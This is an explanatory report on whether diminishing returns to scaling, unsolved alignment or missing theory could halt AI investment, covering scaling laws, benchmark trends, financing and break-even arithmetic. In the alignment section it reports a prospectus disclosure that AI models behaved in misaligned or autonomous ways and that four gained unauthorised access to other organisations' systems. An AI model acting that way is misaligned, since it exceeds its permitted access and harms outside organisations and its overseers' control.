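# Could diminishing returns, unsolved alignment or missing theory halt investment in AI scaling?

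## What is the argument that a technical obstacle could end AI investment?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop artificial intelligence (AI) models that write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. The most capable general models at a given time are called "frontier models". Over the past decade, developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and money to train and run them. The bank JPMorgan Chase expects about $5.5 trillion of capital spending on AI between now and 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI industry’s gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026).

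Investors fund AI scaling because they expect models to keep improving and customers to keep paying. A technical obstacle could undermine that expectation in at least three ways. Larger models might stop improving enough to justify their cost. Developers might fail at alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Or investors might lose patience with a technology whose limits nobody can predict, because no theory explains how well a trained model will perform on cases outside its training data.

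### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model while an algorithm adjusts its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then refine the base model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. Finally, developers build the model into a product and sell access to it.

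By the same report's estimate, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running it adds to the cost, because every answer to a customer uses computing power. "Reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, use more.

Developers do almost all of this spending before the income arrives, because they need chips, buildings and electricity to train a model, and customers pay only once it works. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025 against revenue of about $4.6 billion, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A developer also can't wait for one model to repay its cost before starting on the next. Anthropic told investors in the draft prospectus for its share listing that new releases drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay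 competitive.

Anthropic has therefore promised money long before it can know its revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the company had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. Anthropic must keep growing to pay its bills, as its managers acknowledge. They also warn in the revised prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed".

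### Who supplies the money

Until recently, most AI investment came from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), which paid for data centres with cash from their other businesses. Investment now exceeds that cash. Meta's free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was negative $2.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It had not been negative in over a decade, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026).

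Debt has filled much of the gap. In *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected AI firms to rely more on borrowing, with a rapidly growing role for private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and similar lenders outside the public bond market. Bank of America's count of AI-related dollar debt in 2026 fits that expectation. It comprised $259 billion of investment-grade bonds and $256 billion of private credit and other privately negotiated loans, as 许 (Xu, 2026) reported in September in *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”*.

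Some of this borrowing is done by companies other than those that will use the buildings. A holding company owned 20% by Meta and 80% by the asset manager BlackRock issued $13 billion of debt for a campus of ten data centres in El Paso, Texas. Meta agreed to lease the site for 20 years, and the arrangement keeps the debt off its own balance sheet. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out, have fewer resources behind them. Hindustan Times counts ten listed neoclouds, with combined debts of $100 billion, three times their annual revenue. Only two make a profit.

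Model developers without a profitable older business have relied on investors who buy a stake. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private venture round in May 2026. It listed on the stock market in November, and its final offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, part of which went to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). A further $26 billion came from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Several of these companies sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so they are helping to fund their own customer. The hyperscalers now sell shares as well. Alphabet enlarged its offerings to $84.75 billion in June, and in October Meta planned to raise up to $97.5 billion, according to the news report *Meta eyes record $97.5B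 equity raise for AI*.

The change of source matters because a company can spend its own cash without asking anyone, but it has to persuade lenders and new shareholders each time it needs their money.

### Repricing, slowdown and halt

People who predict that the AI "bubble" will burst often don't say how severe they expect the funding trouble to be. The cases in the table are invented. They assume that AI companies together spent $100 billion on data centres and chips last year, or $25 billion a quarter, and planned to spend $150 billion this year. They also assume that one developer plans a $5 billion training run, larger than any before it.

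| Grade | Definition | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Repricing | Investors pay less for AI shares and debt while construction continues. | Share prices fall 40%. Interest on new bonds rises from 6% to 9%, so borrowing $20 billion costs $1.8 billion a year instead of $1.2 billion. Companies still spend $150 billion, and the training run goes ahead. |
| Slowdown | AI capital expenditure grows more slowly than planned, or stops growing. | Companies spend $115 billion, so growth is 15% instead of 50%. The training run starts six months late. |
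| Halt | AI capital expenditure falls year on year for at least four quarters, and planned larger training runs go unfunded. | Companies spend $22 billion, $19 billion, $16 billion and $13 billion in successive quarters, each below the $25 billion of a year earlier. Nobody funds the training run. |

A halt requires both conditions, so a fall in spending that lasted two quarters and then reversed would count as a slowdown. The grades describe the industry as a whole, but individual companies can fare very differently. During the sell-off of autumn 2026, Morgan Stanley's analysts saw higher borrowing costs dividing AI companies by credit quality, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry* (2026). A neocloud might find no lender while a hyperscaler only pays more interest.

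A training pause differs in that a developer chooses to stop some training or deployment even though continuing could be profitable. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its improvement of AI capabilities, and two months later his company was raising record sums. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

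### The argument in five premises

The case for a halt with a technical cause runs as follows.

1. Scaling continues only while investors expect a return on it.
2. That return depends on further gains in capability and on customers' trust in the models.
3. Nobody has a theory that predicts how far either will go.
4. An obstacle to capability or trust would lower investors' expectations.
5. Lower expectations would cut funding before developers could overcome the obstacle.

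Together, the five premises support the conclusion that investment would stop if a serious obstacle appeared. None of them states that an obstacle exists, so someone who expects no obstacle could accept all five and still expect investment to continue.

The first premise has broad support. Aldasoro and colleagues hold that the boom can last only if AI firms meet high earnings expectations. People who control their companies or care less about ordinary returns may be exceptions. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* points out that Meta's share structure leaves the formal decision with Mark Zuckerberg, and that investors convinced human-level AI is near might even buy computing power cheaply after a crash.

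The second premise is easier to defend for a single company than for the industry. A developer whose model falls behind will lose customers to a better one. If every developer stalled at once, customers would have no better model to move to, and people might keep finding new uses for existing models. But cheaper competitors would have time to catch up. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, in which a smaller model is trained at low cost on the outputs of a stronger one. Although distillation cannot advance the frontier, it can give rivals the abilities of frontier models without their paying to develop them. A general stall could therefore eliminate the profit meant to repay the investment, even if demand held up.

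On the third premise, the same report finds it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Developers have scaling laws, curves fitted to past results that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). These curves do not show where the ceiling is, the level beyond which more capacity would earn too little.

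A technical obstacle could reduce investment by lowering expectations for AI. *Tracking the AI Boom* (EconoFact, 2025), an overview of earlier investment booms, argues that if the use and efficiency of AI tools stopped growing quickly, a "dashed expectations" outcome would become more likely, with investment falling back to normal levels. Expectations would fall further if investors saw the setback as a lasting limit rather than a delay.

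The fifth premise is about timing, and the evidence on it is mixed. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. That more than covers the commitments due within a year but falls far short of those due through 2030, which come to about half of the $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Such a developer could outlast a bad year, though probably not several. Borrowers can also change their source of funds. When the extra interest that lenders demand from AI companies jumped in July 2026, some issuers paused their bond sales. According to Xu's summary, Bank of America's analysts expect companies facing expensive debt to turn to shares and convertible bonds, or to cut capital spending. Of these responses, only cutting spending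 would bring a slowdown or a halt closer.

### Where the three obstacles enter

Diminishing returns threaten the further gains in capability that the second premise requires. The term means that each additional unit of spending buys less than the one before, but returns can diminish on one measure and not on another. A model's error may fall more and more slowly while revenue climbs, if a small improvement lets the model finish a job that a customer will pay for. A better test score can also bring in no new business.

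Unsolved alignment threatens customers' trust, the other half of the same premise. Anthropic's first listed risk factor is that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", and the company disclosed that four of them had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes treats this as an operational risk that grows as businesses let AI agents act on real systems. The consequences he lists include legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security spending, slower deployment and lost trust among corporate customers. Safety research also competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

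The third premise is that there is no theory of generalisation, which is how well a trained model performs on cases outside its training data. Developers built today's models without such a theory, and its absence has not prevented any training run. But without one, an investor looking at a disappointing model has no reliable way to tell whether the next will do better. The missing theory would reduce investment mostly in combination with diminishing returns or unsolved alignment.

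### The rival view

Many observers who worry about a crash expect it to come from finance, demand or politics rather than a technical limit. Noahpinion's *AI vs. the railroads* (2026) argues that even if AI is enormously useful, the companies building data centres could borrow more than they can repay in time. According to the article, revenue has grown faster than spending since the summer of 2025, but so much of the money is now borrowed that any slowdown in revenue growth could cause a crash. Higher interest rates could also cause one. War in the Gulf, persistent inflation and worry about public debt had already pushed up borrowing costs by October 2026.

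Demand can fall short even when a product works as promised. In the 1990s, telecoms companies laid cable for internet traffic that they believed was growing tenfold each year, when it was only doubling. Several of them went bankrupt even though the cable worked. EconoFact distinguishes this kind of failure from dashed expectations and calls it a "profitability bust", in which customers gain from the technology but competition keeps the builders from earning enough to cover their investment.

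Politics is a third way investment could end. In 2026 the US defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. Government contracts made up less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue, but the company warned that the dispute could also affect commercial customers and partners.

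In principle, the order of events would show which account is right. If a technical obstacle were to blame, new models would fall short of expectations or customers would lose trust before funding fell. On the rival account, funding would fall while new models were still improving. Real cases are harder to classify because weak demand is consistent with both. Spending on AI among customers of Ramp, a corporate charge card provider, stayed flat from July to October 2026 as businesses tried to contain costs. Those businesses may have reached the end of their budgets, or they may have found that the latest models were not worth the extra money.

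## Are the returns to scaling diminishing?

Returns to scaling, measured by models' error in predicting text, have been diminishing for as long as researchers have measured them. But the length of the tasks that models can finish has grown fast, and its growth may be speeding up. Much of the disagreement about diminishing returns comes from people using different measures of the same models.

### What a scaling law predicts

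Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure the model's error, or "loss", researchers give it text that was not in its training data and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

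*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives a basic scaling law of this form:

error = floor + A × (compute)^(−α)

The floor is the error that remains no matter how much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The constant A sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and the exponent α sets how quickly the error falls.

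In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found an exponent α of about 0.05 for training compute. Those models were tiny by today's standards, but later estimates barely differ. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a literature survey in which nearly every study that fitted a curve without a floor found an exponent near 0.05.

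With α at 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error, the part above the floor, by 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve with no floor, so in their data these percentages apply to the whole error. If half of a model's error were floor, ten times the compute would cut the total by only 5 or 6% at the same exponent, although a curve fitted with a floor usually has a larger exponent.

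The table applies the exponent to a hypothetical first model that cost $100 million to train. It assumes that cost rises in proportion to compute and that the floor is zero.

| Compute | Cost of the training run | Error left | Extra cost per percentage point of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $100 million | 100% | – |
| 10× | $1 billion | 89.1% | $83 million |
| 100× | $10 billion | 79.4% | $930 million |
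| 1,000× | $100 billion | 70.8% | $10.4 billion |

Each tenfold increase in scale costs ten times as much as the one before and removes slightly less error, so the cost of removing a percentage point of error rises about elevenfold each time. Developers have known this since at least 2020 and have kept building larger models.

Scaling would hit a "wall" if new, larger models did worse than the known power laws predict. The blog note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* argues that "diminishing returns" should also mean this. On a plot of reducible error against compute with both axes logarithmic, the scaling law is a straight line sloping down, and models at a wall would land above it.

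Developers can check for this. When OpenAI trained GPT-4, it fitted a curve with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, that curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on an internal codebase.

However, the line holds only under certain conditions. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times as much data, and that returns diminish if developers increase one without the other. They saw no flattening at the largest scales they tested but noted that performance must level off before error reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the scaling law as a description of the range researchers have tested, with a slope that can differ between settings. A long straight line is therefore good evidence for predicting the effect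 of another tenfold increase in scale, but much weaker evidence for a thousandfold increase.

### How a small fall in error can change what a model does

Customers don't pay for lower prediction error, and a small drop in the average can come from a large improvement on a few important tokens. Suppose one token in a hundred in a computer program is a decisive choice, and a model gives the correct option there a probability of only 10%. A larger model raises this to 80% and predicts every other token as before. Its average error is only about 0.02 lower, against a total that might be close to 1, yet it usually gets the decisive choices right.

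Small gains also compound over long tasks. If a model must get 100 steps right and can't correct its mistakes, it completes the task about 13% of the time at 98% accuracy per step, and about 61% of the time at 99.5%. These figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate how a curve that looks nearly flat can accompany a large change in usefulness. How well prediction error forecasts success on a particular real task is a separate problem.

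Scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) tend to follow an S-curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compiled results for about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. As compute increases, that score rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. If a hundredfold increase in compute lifts a score from 20% to 80%, a standard S-curve implies that the next hundredfold lifts it only to about 98%. Returns on the benchmark then shrink even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

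Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to older models' scores, intending 98% of models to score at or below them. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of that target. Mathematics was the main exception. Newer models scored higher than the older curve allowed for the same pretraining compute, and the ceiling kept rising. Models that had only been pretrained also scored far below the best refined models on mathematics but close to them on tests of knowledge. Better refinement after pretraining can evidently raise some limits that appear to come from a model's size.

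Returns to scaling have grown when measured by task length, a scale with no built-in maximum. The research group METR estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

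### The "wall" debate of 2024

An earlier projection of sharply diminishing returns came from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. CSET calculated that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. On the same trend, a billion-dollar model would reach about 80% and a trillion-dollar model only 90%. But record pass rates had already exceeded those figures when CSET published them, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. The projection covered only the gains from extra compute, which was never developers' only way to improve results.

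In November 2024, several news organisations reported that the leading developers were seeing diminishing returns. As Time summarised the reports, OpenAI's unreleased model Orion had fallen short of expectations in internal tests, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that more computing power no longer brought the same improvements. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once a strong believer in scaling, said that gains from bigger models had levelled off. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, said the industry had hit the wall he had been warning of since 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "there is no wall", and Anthropic said it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws.

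Nearly everyone in the debate stood to gain from one answer or the other. Altman and Anthropic needed investors to believe in further progress, while Sutskever had just founded a company with less computing power than its rivals. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, had talked to people at OpenAI and Anthropic and thought they had simply expected too much, such as a model able to write a PhD thesis. He also noted that GPT-4 had arrived 33 months after GPT-3 with about 100 times the compute, and that another hundredfold increase would need up to a million chips, more than any known cluster then contained.

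The critics were partly right about pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI published the prediction error of its models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same stall from outside the company. OpenAI increased pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but by only another factor of ten after that, with GPT-4.5, which it soon retired.

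This history is poor evidence for a wall in the strict sense. If a developer fails to increase its pretraining, its models' error will stop falling whether or not the scaling law still holds. Evidence of a wall would be a successful larger run that did worse than the scaling law predicted, and no developer has published one.

### What followed

Developers found other ways to use compute, doing more reinforcement learning and building reasoning models. Lee cites METR's estimates that GPT-5.2 could complete tasks about six hours long, compared with four minutes for GPT-4. That is a roughly ninetyfold increase between two models with nearly the same pretraining error.

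Progress on broader measures also sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Scores on very hard tests rose even more abruptly. The best score on the hardest tier of Epoch's FrontierMath problems was about 5% in July 2025, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the best models scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. Six months later, the best score under the foundation's standard conditions was 62.7%. The steep middle of an S-curve produces jumps like these, so they don't mean that underlying ability rose by the same factor, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that progress stopped in 2024.

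Pretraining now appears to be improving again. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which OpenAI published its figures, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for the average error described above. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The newspaper also reports that the recent model began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been setting its models for more than a year, and that the company did not know in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

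In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. They found that error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) takes the figures as confirmation that, as his title puts it, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

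The steep part of the line covers only nine months and comes from one company's measurements of its own code. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI concedes there is little test data. OpenAI may also have failed to correct for a change in how it splits text into tokens, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024 and would not by itself explain a break in 2026.

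The acceleration, if real, may be temporary. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing power it already had. In that case, error would fall quickly while the company caught up and more slowly afterwards. OpenAI's own account is compatible with this. The Free Press Journal reports that the company mainly credits long-term investment in research and compute, and gives only part of the credit to the automation of research.

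A more basic limitation is that the chart plots error against date, not compute. It shows that pretraining error is still falling, which is enough to reject a plateau, but not how much compute each further reduction takes. By the 2020 exponent, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much compute or an equivalent gain in efficiency. OpenAI's returns were better than that curve predicts if it used much less, and worse if it used much more. This is only a rough guide, because Kaplan and colleagues measured the exponent on web text and OpenAI's test data are code.

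### The cost of a better answer

Gundlach and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the cost of running benchmarks on frontier models was growing by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Much of the increase comes from reasoning models, which need a lot of inference (running the trained model). A developer that gets better scores only by letting its models work longer pays for them each time the model is used, rather than once in training.

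In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord made the most detailed case that reinforcement learning scales badly. He started from two charts OpenAI had published of o1's results on a mathematics competition. With 100 times more inference compute, the model's score rose from about 20% to 80%, but with 100 times more reinforcement learning compute it rose only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's later data for o3 fitted this pattern, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

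Ord argued that scaling reinforcement learning had looked cheap because it started so small. If it accounts for 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total cost of training. Once it equals pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. He estimated that a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times more reinforcement learning, which nobody could afford. Since he regarded pretraining as stalled too, he saw only inference as left to scale, and its cost recurs with each use.

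Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs well, but disputes how long the cost lasts. By its very rough estimate, the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to roughly fivefold a year. The savings come from cheaper chips, more concise reasoning, and distilling large models into small ones. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

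Epoch also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and Ord measured the slopes from a handful of points. In a separate study at much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another, so a better method might improve the returns considerably. Epoch is cautious about its own estimate as well, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

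The two cost trends are compatible. A customer who is satisfied with last year's performance pays much less for it this year, while a developer that wants the best score has to pay much more. Epoch's evidence is therefore little reassurance for a company whose business depends on staying at the frontier, except that today's expensive result will soon be cheap enough to sell widely. Whether that brings in enough revenue is a separate question. Ord may well be right about reinforcement learning, but he also concluded that inference was the only kind of scaling left. OpenAI's figures for 2026 contradict that conclusion, unless his doubts about the figures prove correct.

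A newer way to use compute is to run many copies of a model in parallel. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, examined experiments with groups of agents and found that extra copies mostly help to solve many problems faster. They quickly become less useful for solving harder problems and may stop helping altogether, though he admits that the data are sparse. As a possible counterexample, the blog's host mentions that many people attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, to a large swarm of agents.

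### Measurements at the frontier

METR has warned against relying on its longest measurements. As Lee points out, its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few failures from which to estimate the model's upper limit. In May 2026, METR called any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. The apparent speed-up on METR's chart in early 2026 could therefore have been noise. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the models as both improving fast and getting harder to measure in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

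METR has also studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Unreleased models account for part of the result, and someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from a single jump. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part most relevant here, before publication.

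Progress on everyday work looks less impressive. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that the company's models complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. His data cover only four months, but they are closer than a test score to what a customer buys. A report from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI went further and said that scaling is hitting limits, according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* of 10 November 2026, written twelve days before OpenAI published its error figures.

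### What a real plateau would look like

A developer would probably see a plateau before anyone else. Small training runs can predict the error of a large one, so the earliest sign would be a large run with clearly higher error than predicted. A software fault or poor data could explain a single miss, but several in a row, at more than one company and with enough fresh data, would suggest that error was no longer falling with compute as it had before. To check this, outsiders would need a plot of error against compute, measured on the same unseen text for every model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that developers use different test data and that nobody knows the lowest achievable error, so even if published errors levelled off, readers could not tell whether they had reached that minimum.

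Flat pretraining error alone would not show that capability had plateaued. OpenAI's pretraining error barely moved from 2023 to late 2025, yet its models improved enormously. For capability to plateau, the gains from reinforcement learning and inference would have to run out as well. The clearest sign would be benchmark scores that stopped rising through several generations of models while developers kept multiplying their training compute. Models would still have to be failing most of the tasks, to rule out saturation of the test, and the budget for each attempt would have to be held constant, so that longer reasoning could not hide a stall. The length of real tasks that models complete inside companies should also level off, and the cost of matching an older model should fall more slowly.

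A quiet year is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the next large cluster may simply not be finished. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3. In the data available by November 2026, the slow progress on OpenAI's real-world tasks comes closest to a slowdown, while pretraining error and the hardest benchmarks showed the opposite trend.

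## Can AI revenue pay for the next round of spending?

A larger model pays for itself only if the revenue it earns, beyond what the model it replaces would have earned, covers its training and the extra capacity needed to run it. No developer publishes that comparison, but cloud companies publish their spending and sales. In late 2026, their revenue grew very fast, but three of the four hyperscalers each spent more cash than its entire business brought in.

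### Spending, revenue and cash in 2026

The credit-rating agency Moody's expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave to spend about $800 billion on capital projects in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. In the year to June 2026, the six companies generated $644 billion of cash after paying dividends. NDTV Profit gives a higher forecast of $1.04 trillion in 2027 for the four hyperscalers alone. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's strategists expect all AI-related capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off. Levelling off would be a slowdown in investment rather than a halt.

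These totals for 2027 are outsiders' forecasts. Amazon still plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, promised only "meaningfully more" for 2027, according to *Amazon slides on light Q4 sales estimates, high cash burn* (The Straits Times). Microsoft lowered its spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (CNA) reports that Alphabet plans to spend $195–205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, but gave no figure for 2027.

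Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), took in $46.0 billion in the September quarter, 39% more than a year earlier (Amazon, 2026). Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion. Both totals include ordinary storage and computing, and Google's also includes sales of its own AI chips. Only Microsoft and Amazon disclose AI revenue separately. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* puts their combined AI revenue at $60–70 billion a year, against roughly $400 billion of capital spending in 2026.

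Anthropic's annualized revenue, about $68 billion, was roughly 15 times its 2025 revenue. OpenAI publishes no accounts, and press reports of its revenue often rely on unnamed sources. Adding AI developers' revenue to the cloud companies' would count some money twice. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays $60 of it to AWS for computing, the two companies together report $160 in revenue, but only $100 came from a customer outside the industry.

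According to Singh's *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?*, Amazon's free cash flow in the September quarter was nearly −$35 billion and Microsoft's was +$18.6 billion. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion and Meta's was −$2.1 billion, so the four companies together spent about $27 billion more than they brought in. The larger deficit that Amazon itself highlights, $42.4 billion, covers twelve months.

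US companies have a full audit only once a year, so all these September figures are unaudited company statements or calculations from them. Figures for the whole of 2025, such as Amazon's capital spending, come from a year with audited accounts. Reported profits can also mislead, because they can include income that did not come from customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mainly from its investments in Anthropic.

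### How much revenue $1 trillion of capacity needs

The following example is illustrative. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion, half on chips that last five years and half on buildings that last 20, and that the cost of capital, the yearly return their lenders and shareholders require, is 10%. The capital charge is the equal yearly payment that would repay the money with that return, as on a mortgage:

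yearly charge = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here r is the cost of capital and n is the life of the asset in years. The chips cost $132 billion a year and the buildings $59 billion, for a total capital charge of $191 billion. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue, the remaining 60% must cover that charge, so the companies need about $318 billion of revenue a year.

The table shows the revenue needed each year under other assumptions.

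| Life of the chips | 6% cost of capital | 10% cost of capital | 15% cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $270 billion | $318 billion | $382 billion |
| 3 years | $384 billion | $433 billion | $498 billion |
| 2 years | $527 billion | $578 billion | $646 billion |

The revenue needed to break even depends more on how long the chips last than on the cost of capital. Cutting their life from five years to three adds $115 billion, while raising the cost of capital from 10% to 15% adds $64 billion. A rise of one percentage point adds only about $12 billion, so somewhat higher interest rates would have little effect on the break-even point. A refusal by lenders to lend at all would be more serious.

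Nobody knows how long today's chips will remain worth using. The Business Times suggests two to five years, because new chips outperform old ones so quickly. Chips also lose value while they wait for a building or a power connection. If the $500 billion of chips in the example sat idle for their first year, the companies would have to recover the cost in the remaining four, and the yearly charge on the chips would rise from $132 billion to $174 billion. Moody's expects chip shortages and limited power to make US data centres slower and more expensive to build than planned.

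Company accounts use depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset over its expected life but leaves out the return that investors require. In the example, depreciation would be $125 billion a year if spread evenly, so the companies would report an operating profit on any revenue above $208 billion, even though they need $318 billion to earn 10%. Managers who assume too long a life for their chips will report higher profits until they have to write the chips off. Because depreciation starts only when an asset enters service, current profits do not yet include the cost of unfinished data centres.

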